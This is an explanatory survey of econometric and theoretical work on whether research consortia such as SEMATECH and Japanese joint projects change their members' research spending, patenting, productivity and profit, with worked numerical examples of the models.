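# Econometric evidence on whether research consortia improve their members' innovation

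## What a research consortium is and how its effect is measured

A research consortium is a group of firms, often competitors, that pays for research together and gives every member access to the results. The members agree on how to divide the costs and results before the work starts. The research usually stops short of a finished product, so that members can still compete for sales.

Economists became interested in consortia because they could help with two problems in private research. First, when a firm discovers something, other firms often learn from it without paying, a benefit called a spillover. A firm that counts only its own gain will then spend less on research than would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole. Second, several firms may pay separately for the same experiment. Econometric studies test whether consortia help with either problem.

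Bilateral alliances and patent pools resemble consortia but raise different questions. In a bilateral alliance, two firms cooperate, usually by contract on a defined project or through a jointly owned company. Two partners can watch each other and bargain over terms, but a group of a dozen needs common rules for what each member pays and receives. *Balancing Collaboration and Competition* (2011), an economic survey by the World Intellectual Property Organization, notes that the temptation to let others do the work can grow with the number of partners. A patent pool may also have many members, but they share patents they already hold, sometimes licensing them to outsiders as a package, while a consortium funds new research.

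A firm can receive a research subsidy without having partners, but subsidies and consortia often come together. Japan created a legal form for joint research in 1961, and direct subsidies to individual companies then fell considerably. According to Sakakibara's *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, firms that wanted substantial support after that had to form a consortium. The measured effect of such a consortium therefore includes the effect of the subsidy, unless the study separates the two.

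Some consortia also share less than the definition implies. Suzanne Majewski, of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, examined contracts for collaborative research and found that direct competitors were more likely to outsource the research. Her results suggest that many consortia organise themselves to avoid spillovers between members.

Most of the evidence comes from consortia in the United States, Japan and Europe. In the United States, 14 semiconductor makers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve manufacturing technology, and the federal government paid about half the budget. Japanese ministries have sponsored joint projects since 1959, and Sakakibara counted 237 of them up to 1992, with 1,171 participating companies. In Europe, governments launched EUREKA in 1985 to support industrial projects across borders, while the European Community, later the European Union, funded collaborative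 research through its multi-year Framework Programmes. The data include very few purely private consortia. Firms often keep these secret because, as executives told Sakakibara, rivals can infer from a consortium's existence where a company's research is heading.

### What the studies measure

Research intensity is a firm's research and development spending as a percentage of its sales. It can be calculated directly from company accounts and used to compare firms of different sizes. In 1989, US industry spent 3.1 per cent of sales on research, while firms that made semiconductors for the open market spent 12.3 per cent. Irwin and Klenow (1996) used research intensity as the main outcome in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, their study of SEMATECH.

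The ratio of research spending to sales rises when sales fall, even if the firm does no more research. Young firms can have high ratios because their research has not yet led to products, which is why Irwin and Klenow adjusted for firm age. Company accounts also give one research figure for the whole firm, whereas a consortium may target a small part of its technology. The total would not reveal whether a firm was running a parallel in-house programme on the consortium's subject. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, report that SEMATECH members' published research spending includes their contributions to the consortium. A member that paid its fee by cancelling an internal project of the same cost would therefore show no change in that spending.

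A more basic difficulty is that research spending is an input. Suppose five firms each spend $1 million testing the same new machine. If they form a consortium, test the machine once for $1 million and share the report, their combined spending drops by $4 million and every firm still learns what it would have learned alone. If four of the firms instead each cancel a $1 million project that nobody else was running, combined spending drops by the same amount, but the knowledge those projects would have produced is lost.

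Research intensity is not enough to distinguish these cases. In Flamm and Wang's general form of the harmless case, a dollar of joint research replaces a dollar inside each of *N* members, so total spending falls by *N* − 1 dollars while effective research stays the same. Effective research means a firm's own research plus the usable part of the research it receives from others. A rise in spending is also ambiguous, because it may pay for new discoveries or for the in-house staff a member needs to understand the consortium's results.

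Patent counts come closer to measuring output. Branstetter and Sakakibara used them in the main Japanese study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, because they thought it practically impossible to trace a consortium's effect on the production costs of large firms with many products. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's stated goals to classes of patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted each member's patents in those classes before, during and after the project.

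The method assumes that firms patent some fraction of their useful inventions, and it allows that fraction to differ between firms and industries. If joining a consortium makes a firm more willing to patent what it would have invented anyway, the firm will look more inventive than it is. The patent classes are also broader than the projects, so the counts include related work that the consortium may have had little to do with. Patent counts can also understate a consortium's effect, because some inventions are not patentable and much of what researchers learn from one another is never written down. This omission could be serious, since the Japanese research managers Sakakibara surveyed cited benefits such as the training of researchers rather than commercial products.

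Patents also differ enormously in value. To correct partly for this, Branstetter and Sakakibara separately counted the patents that Japanese firms obtained in the United States. Translating an application and adapting it to the American system takes effort, so a firm is unlikely to do it for an idea it considers of little value.

Patent counts alone can't show whether cooperation helps, since a larger budget should produce more patents with or without it. Branstetter and Sakakibara therefore held each project's private and public funding constant and tested whether patenting still rose. Their funding figures were rough, because they knew each consortium's total budget but generally had to assume that it was spread evenly over members and years.

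Labour productivity is closer to what a government hopes to gain from its support. Irwin and Klenow measured its growth as the growth of a firm's sales, adjusted for price changes, minus the growth of its workforce. In their sample of semiconductor firms, productivity grew by 9.3 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 25.4 percentage points, so an effect of one or two points from a consortium would be very hard to detect. Research takes time to affect production, so a study that stops early may miss the gain. Also, because the price adjustment uses an index for the whole industry, a firm that raises its prices faster than its rivals will appear to have become more productive.

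Profit shows whether the members benefited financially. Irwin and Klenow measure it as sales minus labour and material costs, divided by either the book value of the firm's assets or sales. A consortium can succeed without raising profit. If joint research lowers every member's costs and the members compete hard, prices fall and most of the gain goes to customers. Profit can also rise for reasons unrelated to research, such as a weaker currency or a trade agreement that keeps out foreign rivals.

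### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Nobody can observe what a consortium member would have done had it stayed out. Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because firms do not join at random. Governments look for participants with strong research programmes because they want a return on the subsidy. Firms also choose whether to join, and Sakakibara found that companies in Japan with greater research capabilities and past consortium experience joined more often. Branstetter and Sakakibara call this selection problem probably the greatest econometric difficulty in the field.

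The gap between members and other firms can be large even before a consortium begins. In Irwin and Klenow's sample, the firms that later joined SEMATECH spent an average of 10.5 per cent of sales on research before 1988, while the others spent 7.4 per cent. Someone who compared the two groups only after SEMATECH opened might credit the consortium with a difference that predated it.

The comparison group may not be representative of the industry either. Klette, Møen and Griliches (1999), in *Do Subsidies to Commercial R&D Reduce Market Failures?*, point out that firms that receive research support are not a random sample, and neither are firms that never apply. A firm may stay out of a consortium because it has little interest in the technology, or because it is so far ahead that it would give away more than it learned. These reasons would bias the comparison in opposite directions.

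The timing of consortia also makes their effect hard to measure. Governments tend to set them up in fields that already look promising, where patenting might have risen anyway. Comparing members with their own past does not solve this problem, because the earlier period came before the rise.

### Remedies for selection

Fixed effects deal with differences between firms that last. They are terms in a regression, one for each firm and one for each year. In its simplest form the regression is

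*y*<sub>it</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub> + *c*<sub>t</sub> + *b* × *Member*<sub>it</sub> + *e*<sub>it</sub>

where *y* is the outcome for firm *i* in year *t*, say its research intensity. The term *a* absorbs whatever is permanently high or low about the firm, and *c* absorbs whatever happened to all firms in that year. *Member* equals 1 in the years when the firm belongs to the consortium and 0 otherwise, and *e* is what remains unexplained. The number of interest is *b*, which now depends on whether a firm departs from its own usual level when it is a member, after allowing for the year.

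Fixed effects can change the estimate a great deal. Without them, Branstetter and Sakakibara found what looked like a large and lasting rise in members' patenting relative to other firms. When they added a fixed effect for each firm's participation in each consortium, the rise shrank to about 5 per cent, measured in US patents. Fixed effects cannot remove differences that change over time. If a firm appoints an ambitious research director who both expands the laboratory and signs up for the consortium, the consortium's estimated effect will include the effect of the expansion.

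Difference-in-differences applies the same logic to groups. It subtracts the change among comparable non-members from the change among members over the same period. With two groups and two periods, it gives the same estimate as the regression above. In this invented example, a consortium starts at the beginning of the third period, and the figures are average patents per firm per year.

| | Two periods before | Period just before | After the start |
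|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| Non-members | 32 | 40 | 48 |

After the consortium starts, members have 27 more patents a year than non-members, but a gap of 20 existed before it started. Members gained 15 patents a year over their own past level, while non-members gained 8. Difference-in-differences subtracts the non-members' gain from the members' gain, which gives 15 − 8 = 7 patents per firm per year as the effect of membership.

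The result assumes that members would also have gained 8 patents without the consortium. The first column gives a reason to doubt this. Between the first two periods, before the consortium existed, members gained 15 patents and non-members 8, the same as they did later. If members would have continued on this trend without the consortium, they would have reached 75 patents anyway, and the consortium's effect is zero. A researcher with only the last two columns would have reported an effect of 7 patents, perhaps with a small standard error.

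Several years of data from before a consortium begins can help test whether members and non-members would have followed parallel trends without it. If their trends were parallel in those years, the assumption is somewhat more credible, though something else may still have pushed the groups apart just as the members joined. Some of Branstetter and Sakakibara's regressions adjust for a firm's average patenting before the project, but this protects less than it might appear to, because an average doesn't show whether the firm's patenting was already rising.

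Spillovers can also bias the estimate. Klette and colleagues warn that a support programme may affect firms outside it, which makes a valid comparison group hard to build. Suppose that members and non-members in the example really had been on parallel paths, and that non-members gained 3 of their 8 patents by reading the consortium's results. Without the consortium, both groups would have gained 5 patents. Members gained 15, so membership added 10, but the method gives an estimate of 7 because it subtracts all 8 of the non-members' patents. If the consortium had instead taken business from outsiders and led them to cut research, the method would overstate the gain. Because it measures members relative to non-members, it cannot by itself show the consortium's combined effect on both groups.

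Matching is meant to improve the comparison group by selecting non-members that resemble the members in size, products or past research. Flamm and Wang's inspection of the 71 firms in Irwin and Klenow's study shows why this is needed. Only 11 of the firms made a broad range of integrated circuits, including all 6 SEMATECH members in the sample. Ten others designed chips but didn't manufacture any, and 12 were not directly involved in semiconductor production. Such firms are a doubtful guide to what Intel would have spent on research had SEMATECH never existed.

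But close matching shrinks the sample. When Flamm and Wang kept only the broad producers, their estimates became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Researchers can also match firms only on characteristics they observe. Two firms with the same sales and patents may still differ in how much they expect from a new technology, and that expectation may be why one of them joined.

Researchers can correct for such hidden differences with an instrument, a variable that affects whether a firm joins a consortium but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose 60 per cent of large firms and 20 per cent of small firms join, and research intensity then falls by 0.4 percentage points more among the large firms. If size affects this change only through membership, the difference of 40 percentage points in the share of firms joining must account for the whole gap. Dividing the 0.4-point gap by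 that difference, written as 0.4, gives the effect on a firm that joins, which is a fall of one percentage point in research intensity.

Irwin and Klenow tried using firm size as an instrument for membership. They argued that large firms had more to gain from SEMATECH in absolute terms, and they found no correlation between size and research intensity in the years before it. But size predicted membership poorly, which is a common problem with instruments. If 42 per cent of large firms and 40 per cent of small ones had joined, the estimate would have divided the difference in their outcomes by 0.02, making any accidental difference between the two groups fifty times bigger. Size would be a bad instrument in a study of patent counts anyway, because large firms patent more for many reasons unrelated to consortia.

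Instruments can also correct bias caused by how a regression is specified. Irwin and Klenow's full regression includes the previous year's research intensity, because firms change their budgets slowly. Flamm and Wang point out that combining such a term with fixed effects gives biased estimates when the data cover few years. They worked with year-to-year changes instead and used older values of research intensity, along with company assets, as instruments. This removes the bias in large samples but widens the margins of error.

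Another method compares members with firms that applied to join and were rejected. These firms share the members' interest in the technology and willingness to cooperate, which balance sheets do not record. However, the reason for the rejection matters. SEMATECH rejected the US subsidiary of Hitachi in 1988 because it admitted only American-owned firms, and one foreign-owned applicant does not show what the members would have done without the consortium. The method needs a programme that receives many applications and ranks them. Even then, the rejected proposals are presumably weaker on average, so the most convincing version compares applicants that narrowly passed with applicants that narrowly failed. Where groups of firms apply together, some rejected groups may go ahead with their own money, and the comparison then measures what the grant added to cooperation that would have taken place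 anyway.

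## How a consortium can change its members' research: sharing results and committing money

A good comparison group can show how much a consortium changed its members' research, but not why. Irwin and Klenow proposed two explanations.

Under the sharing hypothesis, members learn the same things for less money because they stop duplicating each other's work. Under the commitment hypothesis, the consortium binds its members to fund research that each would otherwise leave to others. Both can be true of one consortium, which may run some projects that members would have carried out anyway and others that nobody would have paid for.

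### Sharing: the same knowledge for less money

Irwin and Klenow assume that research affects a firm's costs and sales only through its effective research, which they write as

*E*<sub>i</sub> = *R*<sub>i</sub> + (1 + *s*) × *u*<sub>i</sub> × *C*

Here *R* is what firm *i* spends on its own research and *C* is the total that all members pay to the consortium. The subsidy rate *s* equals 1 when the government matches the members' payments dollar for dollar. The term *u* is the usefulness of consortium research to the firm. If *u* is 0.1, a dollar of consortium research is worth as much to the firm as 10 cents spent in its own laboratory. Usefulness can differ between members, for example because large firms have more say over the research programme.

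Suppose ten firms each have sales of $1 billion and spend $100 million a year on research. They form a consortium, and each pays dues of 1 per cent of sales, or $10 million. The government doubles the total from $100 million to $200 million. If *u* is 0.1, each member receives research worth $20 million to it.

Before the consortium, each firm spent $100 million on research, the point at which another dollar would no longer have paid for itself. The consortium doesn't change that calculation, because the dues are fixed and a dollar spent in the firm's own laboratory still adds one dollar to its effective research. The firm therefore still wants $100 million of effective research. It now gets $20 million of that from the consortium, so it cuts its own research to $80 million. Including dues, it spends $90 million, $10 million less than before.

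For *N* equal members that pay dues of *d* per cent of sales, the consortium replaces own research worth (1 + *s*)*uNd* per cent of sales, while the dues add *d* per cent. The net result is

Fall in total research spending = [(1 + *s*)*uN* − 1] × *d*

Under the sharing hypothesis, the more useful the consortium's research is, the less members spend, so a large cut is a sign of success. The formula holds only while members still do some research of their own. If the consortium provides more research than a firm would have chosen to do alone, the firm's own research drops to zero and its effective research rises.

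For SEMATECH's 14 members, with dues of about 1 per cent of sales and a matching grant, the formula predicts a fall of (28*u* − 1) per cent of sales. Members would save money if *u* were above 1/28, or about 0.036. Irwin and Klenow also derive an upper limit on *u*. Members had been spending about 10 per cent of sales on research, so at a *u* of 0.36 the consortium would have replaced all of it. They continued to do most of their research themselves, so *u* must have been well below 0.36.

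Part of the members' saving may come from the subsidy. In the example with ten firms, the members together save $100 million and the government pays $100 million, so firms and taxpayers combined spend as much as before and get the same effective research. The formula implies that combined spending falls only if *uN* is greater than 1, meaning that a dollar of consortium research is worth more than a dollar to the members combined. Company accounts would show lower research spending whether or not combined spending fell.

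Sharing also depends on compulsory dues. If a member of the ten-firm consortium volunteered an extra dollar, the government would match it, and the resulting research would be worth $2 to the ten members together but only 20 cents to that member. Each member would do better to spend the dollar in its own laboratory. Irwin and Klenow therefore argue that a consortium based on sharing needs a minimum contribution. Compulsory dues are compatible with both hypotheses, which differ on whether members would have done the research anyway.

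Under the sharing hypothesis, a member's profit rises immediately by the amount it saves. Its productivity stays the same and non-members are unaffected, because the member knows no more than it would have known alone. But if consortium research were equally useful to everyone, all but the smallest firms should want to join. To explain why many semiconductor firms stayed out of SEMATECH, Irwin and Klenow have to assume that its research was less useful to some firms than to others.

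Flamm and Wang object that if members earn more because they share research, new firms have a reason to enter the industry, and the new firms' research offsets part of the fall in spending. The industry's total effective research could then rise, even though each original member's effective research stayed the same.

### Commitment: setting research budgets together

Under the commitment hypothesis, members pay for research that would not otherwise take place. Irwin and Klenow reason that total spending can then rise by at most the amount of the dues, and that it reaches this limit if the consortium's projects replace none of the members' own. For SEMATECH, the limit was about $100 million a year, the members' half of the budget.

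The economic reason for such a commitment is that firms choosing alone ignore what their research does for others. But one firm's research can also harm another by making it a stronger competitor. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out which effect is larger in a model with two firms that make the same product. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. They always compete for sales, but they may set their research budgets either separately or together. The model assumes

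Price = *a* − *b*(*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub>)

Unit cost of firm 1 = *A* − *x*<sub>1</sub> − β*x*<sub>2</sub>

Cost of firm 1's research = γ*x*<sub>1</sub>² / 2

Each firm produces *q* units and does research *x*, measured by how much it lowers the firm's own unit cost. If the spillover rate β is 0.2, research that lowers one firm's unit cost by $10 also lowers the other's by $2. The cost of research rises with the square of *x*, so each further dollar cut from unit cost costs more than the last.

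When the firms compete for sales, firm 1 produces

*q*<sub>1</sub> = [*m* + (2 − β)*x*<sub>1</sub> + (2β − 1)*x*<sub>2</sub>] / 3*b*

where *m* = *a* − *A* is the demand margin, the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the unit cost before research. The term (2β − 1) gives the effect of firm 2's research on firm 1. A fall in firm 1's own cost raises its output by twice as much as an equal fall in firm 2's cost reduces it. Firm 2's research lowers firm 1's cost by β and firm 2's own cost by 1, so the net effect is proportional to 2β − 1. Below a spillover rate of one half, firm 1 loses more from its rival's lower costs than it gains from the spillover. Above one half, it gains more than it loses.

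Before paying for research, each firm earns *bq*². A firm that decides alone adds research until the extra earnings equal the extra cost, at the point where 2(2 − β)*q*/3 = γ*x*. If the two firms decide together, they also count the effect on the partner. This replaces (2 − β) with (2 − β) + (2β − 1), which is 1 + β. Since 1 + β is larger than 2 − β only when β is above one half, joint decisions raise research only above that spillover rate. The amounts of research are

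Separate decisions: *x* = *m*(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Joint decisions: *x* = *m*(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²]

The table shows the results for a demand margin of 100, a demand slope *b* of 1 and a research-cost parameter γ of 2.

| Per firm | Spillover 0.2, separate decisions | Spillover 0.2, joint decisions | Spillover 0.8, separate decisions | Spillover 0.8, joint decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
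| Research (*x*) | 26.3 | 15.9 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| Research spending | 693 | 252 | 308 | 977 |
| Fall in unit cost, including spillover | 31.6 | 19.0 | 31.6 | 56.3 |
| Output | 43.9 | 39.7 | 43.9 | 52.1 |
| Profit | 1,231 | 1,323 | 1,616 | 1,736 |

At the low spillover rate, joint decisions reduce research spending by almost two-thirds. The firms share no more than they did before, so the cut comes from agreeing to do less research, not from ending duplication. Their production costs therefore fall by less, and customers get fewer goods at a higher price. At the high rate, joint decisions triple spending, and customers gain. Profit rises in both cases, since firms that decide together could have kept their old budgets. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, the best amount of research for society is higher than what firms choose under either arrangement, so the cut at low spillovers moves them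 further away from it.

The agreement also has to be binding. At a spillover rate of 0.8, suppose one firm keeps its promise to do 31.3 units of research while the other secretly chooses whatever amount is most profitable. The second firm cuts its research to 18.8 and earns 1,865 instead of 1,736. The first earns only 1,484, less than the 1,616 it would have made with no agreement.

Irwin and Klenow saw a similar weakness in SEMATECH, because no firm had to join and members could leave with two years' notice. If SEMATECH mainly funded research with high spillovers, firms should have been tempted to stay out and let others pay. In that case, they thought, the subsidy and members' early access to new equipment were needed to explain why any firm joined. At first, an equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. SEMATECH suspended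 this rule in late 1991 after strong criticism from non-members and equipment makers.

The case for a subsidy is less clear than the two hypotheses might suggest. Irwin and Klenow argue that sharing results does not justify one, because firms already profit from ending duplicate research. Flamm and Wang respond with a point the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1962. Even if nobody can copy an invention, its inventor may earn less than it is worth to society, because the inventor usually cannot charge each user the most that user would pay. A subsidy could then be justified even without spillovers. But a race for a patent can lead firms to do too much research.

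d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in an erratum to their article, suggest that the spillover rate is higher for generic research at an early stage than for the development of a specific product. A consortium for basic research is therefore more likely to be in the range where joint decisions raise spending. They add that the terms of cooperation can also change the spillover rate. Members with a common laboratory might share everything, which would bring the rate to 1. The comparison in the table leaves out this effect because it holds the rate constant when the firms begin to cooperate.

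### Pooling results without agreeing on budgets

If members pool their results but each still chooses its own research budget, a firm's spending also helps its competitors, and the firm can use their results without paying for any research itself. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that this arrangement leads to less technological improvement and higher prices than independent research. They found that pooling results and setting budgets together produced the largest combined benefit for firms and customers when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and in most cases when they compete on price.

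In models of this kind, spillovers apply to research spending, whereas in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model they apply to the resulting cost reductions. The earlier example can be recalculated on this basis with the same demand and research costs, which means that a firm's unit cost falls by the square root of its effective research. With a spillover rate of 0.2, a dollar that one firm spends adds 20 cents to the other's effective research. Pooling raises the rate to 1, so the same dollar adds a full dollar.

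| Per firm | Separate research | Pooled results, separate budgets | Pooled results, joint budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 521 | 78 | 408 |
| Fall in unit cost | 25.0 | 12.5 | 28.6 |
| Profit | 1,215 | 1,328 | 1,429 |

When members pool results but keep separate budgets, research spending falls by 85 per cent and costs fall only half as much. The firms still earn more than before because they save so much on research, so members may be satisfied with a consortium that slows technical progress. If they also set a joint budget, they spend 22 per cent less than they would separately and still reduce costs more. Sharing makes each dollar of research more productive, and the joint budget stops members from relying on one another to pay. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, likewise describe full sharing with a joint budget as better for profits and prices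 than either sharing or joint budgets alone.

The predicted cost reduction can differ greatly depending on whether research results or research spending spills over. Suppose two firms each spend 100 on research, which lowers each firm's unit cost by 10, and then share everything. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, where results spill over, the reductions add up to 20 for both firms. A single laboratory would have to spend 400 to achieve that, twice what the two firms spent together. The model therefore implicitly assumes that the laboratories never make the same discovery. If spending spills over instead, the combined 200 counts as one research budget and lowers each firm's cost by 14.1.

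*Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000) compared the two models and found that they conflict on key conclusions. It describes d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's version as being of questionable validity when spillovers are large, because the firms' combined research then has increasing returns. The tripling of research spending in the first table is therefore less reliable than the reduction at low spillovers.

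Which form of cooperation works worst can also depend on what spills over. In the type of model that Kamien and colleagues use, according to Flamm and Wang's summary, pooling results with separate budgets gives the least effective research at any spillover rate. This is not true of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. If the spillover rate without pooling is 0.2, pooling results with separate budgets lowers each firm's unit cost by 28.6, while setting budgets together without pooling lowers it by 19.0.

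SEMATECH does not fit either kind of model well. Its members paid fixed dues for common projects but competed through their own research, which they tried to keep private. The models also generally assume that every firm in the industry joins, and none of the models Flamm and Wang reviewed includes a subsidy.

### Rivalry between members

Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, studied how the terms of an agreement affect research when any number of firms may join. In his model, firms decide whether to join, then agree how to divide costs and how much of their results to share. They then choose their research and compete for customers.

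Dividing costs gives members a reason to do more research. If four members split all costs equally, a member that carries out a $1 million project pays $250,000 of it. Sharing results has the opposite effect if each member still pays for its own projects, because a member can use the others' discoveries without doing the work. Katz shows that free cross-licensing, in which firms agree to let each other use their future discoveries without payment, reduces innovation even though it makes research more efficient.

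Members have less reason to fund joint research when competition passes the gains on to customers. If several firms sell identical products and undercut each other until the price equals their cost, a consortium that lowers everyone's unit cost by $5 also lowers the price by $5. The members earn nothing from the research, so none of them wants to fund it. If they sell in unrelated markets, however, each can keep its own gain. Katz finds that industry-wide agreements tend to be most beneficial when competition is weak, spillovers already exist and members can share a large part of the results. Such agreements also suit basic research better than development.

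Cost shares can even discourage research. If members expect one another's projects to hurt their profits, they can agree that a firm must pay more than the full cost of any project it starts. Members could use such an agreement to slow innovation, but Katz does not expect this to be a problem as long as they can still do research outside the consortium. SEMATECH did not restrict its members' independent research.

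Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, give a more general rule, which is that joint decisions raise research if one member's projects increase the others' profits and lower it if those projects reduce the others' profits. Firms racing for the same patent harm each other, because a larger budget for one reduces the others' chance of winning. Joint decisions therefore tend to lower research when patents are strong and the members are close rivals. Weak patents can reverse this by letting the losers use much of what the winner discovers. Firms with complementary products, such as a machine and the goods made with it, can also benefit from each other's progress even if no knowledge leaks between them.

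Katz and Ordover also warn that, without a consortium, firms might still have licensed their discoveries to one another. Some of the knowledge would then have spread anyway, so a comparison with completely separate research would overstate what the consortium contributed. It would also overstate the duplication that the consortium avoided, since a firm that can buy a licence may not need to repeat the research.

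Katz's model predicts that consortia produce better results where potential spillovers are high and members rarely compete in the same markets. Branstetter and Sakakibara later tested both predictions on Japanese consortia. They also allowed for the possibility, which Katz had left out, that other members' research could make a firm's own research more productive.

### When shared research makes private research worthwhile

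Irwin and Klenow's prediction of lower spending depends on the assumption that consortium research is a perfect substitute for members' own research. Flamm and Wang point out that no empirical evidence supported this assumption. They give an example in which the two are complements, so shared research makes a firm's own research more worthwhile.

In their example, two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting their own final projects. Each preliminary project costs $10 million, and each final project costs $20 million and leads to a product that brings in $45 million. A company working alone would spend $50 million, so neither company begins. If they share the preliminary projects, each pays $15 million for those and $20 million for its own final project. Each then earns $10 million after costs, so both go ahead, and their combined research spending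 rises from zero to $70 million.

Sharing the cost of the early work is enough for this to happen, even if neither company learns anything from the other's final project or promises to carry one out.

If the product brought in $60 million instead, both companies would have gone ahead alone and spent $100 million between them. The same consortium would then reduce their spending to $70 million without producing any new knowledge. The consortium runs the same projects in both cases, and its members do the same research afterwards, so its effect depends entirely on what the companies would have done without it.

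Joint and private research can also complement each other when firms adjust their budgets gradually. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that do both at the same time, and the information they exchange as partners improves their private research. In the model, joint research makes up between 20 and 80 per cent of the total, with a larger share when spillovers are higher. A consortium could therefore replace some of its members' projects and encourage others, and total spending would show only the net effect.

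### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts for members, compared with what they would have done without the consortium. The last row covers the case where members set their budgets together but little knowledge spills over between them.

| | Research spending | Patents | Productivity | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Falls by [(1 + *s*)*uN* − 1]*d* per cent of sales | No change in number, but more per dollar spent | No change | Rises immediately by the amount saved |
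| Commitment | Rises by at most the dues | Rise after a delay | Grows faster after a delay | Falls at first, then rises |
| Complementarity | Rises if new private projects cost more than members save on shared work | Rise after a delay | Grows faster after a delay | Rises once the private projects pay off |
| Joint decisions with low spillovers | Falls | Fall | Grows more slowly | Rises |

The predictions for patents hold only if the patent count includes patents held by the consortium itself. If research moves from members' laboratories to a consortium that keeps its own patents, the members' own patent counts can fall even though they know as much as before.

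Research spending can fall because members share results, because they agreed to do less research when spillovers were low, or because they pooled results and then each relied on the others to pay for research. It can fall even when a consortium produces new knowledge, as in the recalculated example, where a joint budget reduced spending from 521 to 408 per firm. Flamm and Wang therefore reject Irwin and Klenow's use of lower spending as evidence for the sharing hypothesis.

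Patents and productivity are better measures for telling whether members are sharing results or have agreed to do less research, because only the agreement reduces their effective research. If members are sharing, neither measure should change, but an imprecise study will often find no clear change whatever the consortium did. Such a result supports the sharing hypothesis only if the estimate is precise enough to rule out a meaningful gain or loss.

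A rise in spending would count against pure sharing but could reflect commitment or complementarity. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know where the extra money went, because commitment raises spending on the joint projects while complementarity raises spending on members' own projects. Company accounts usually combine the two kinds of spending.

Profit is even less informative because it eventually rises in every row of the table. Savings from sharing should appear immediately and gains from new research should take at least a year, but other market changes can easily hide a difference of a year or two.

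Branstetter and Sakakibara's method of holding research funding constant has a similar limitation. If members then produce more patents, their research has become more productive, but the method cannot distinguish whether they gained access to ideas they would not have had alone or stopped duplicating each other's work and spent the savings on other research.

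## SEMATECH and its members' research spending

Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH led its members to spend about $300 million a year less on research. They concluded that this fit the hypothesis that members shared research, and so duplicated less of it, better than the hypothesis that SEMATECH committed them to do more. Flamm and Wang later reworked the same data and found that the result depended heavily on how they specified the regression.

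### What the members paid for

In the mid-1980s, Japanese chip makers were taking market share from American firms, whose factories had fallen behind. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Gordon Moore of Intel said that American plants got 80 to 90 per cent of their wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, through production, compared with 98 per cent in Japanese plants. He said Japanese plants also processed two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment. Moore thought American firms were designing devices well, so they looked for help with manufacturing.

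The founding members were AT&T, Advanced Micro Devices, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. According to a history that Flamm and Wang cite, the members always accounted for at least 75 per cent of US semiconductor sales before foreign firms joined. SEMATECH's by-laws barred it from selling chips, so it did not compete with the firms that paid for it.

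Each member paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with chip sales of $50 million therefore paid 2 per cent, while one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3 per cent. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor objected to the dues and said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more. About 220 of the roughly 400 technical staff at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, were on loan from members for 6 to 30 months.

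The federal matching grant came from the Defense Department and totalled about $850 million, by Moore's count.

SEMATECH first planned to develop complete manufacturing processes. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described a plan to make two kinds of memory chip at factory scale with 0.8-micron technology in 1989, and to start using 0.5-micron technology, whose smaller features fit more circuits on each chip, the next year. Moore recalled that the plan went badly, partly because some members expected to receive the next generation of technology while others expected joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume.

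SEMATECH then shifted its spending toward equipment makers. It spent less than $30 million on projects with them in 1989 but about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, according to figures that Irwin and Klenow collected. It also cut its purchases of equipment for experiments on its own production lines from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. Some of the new projects failed. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a $75 million investment in GCA, an American maker of the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers. GCA closed despite the investment.

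This change complicates any test of the two hypotheses. By testing a machine once for all its members, SEMATECH could replace tests that each would otherwise have paid for. The money it gave suppliers to develop better machines was more likely to fund work that each member would have left to others. An estimate averaged over 1988 to 1993 includes both kinds of project.

SEMATECH at first licensed its knowledge only to members for two years, then to other American firms for a small royalty. It later dropped the two-year restriction and the one-year wait for new equipment, though members could still buy SEMATECH-funded equipment six to nine months before anyone else. The non-members in Irwin and Klenow's comparison group could therefore benefit from SEMATECH's work too, especially towards the end of the period.

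LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they would leave, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had moved away from developing advanced manufacturing processes and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. Essentially no new American firms joined to replace them, which Moore considered one of SEMATECH's disappointments.

In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up its federal subsidy. The matching funds ended in 1996, and SEMATECH opened its membership to foreign firms that year, according to *Government as Network Catalyst* (2019).

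### Irwin and Klenow's estimates

Irwin and Klenow used the published accounts, from 1970 to 1993, of 71 American firms whose main business was semiconductors. The sample had 689 firm-years, each being one firm's figures for one year. Only 6 of SEMATECH's 14 members were in the sample: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. Because two of these left SEMATECH early, members supplied just 32 firm-years after it began.

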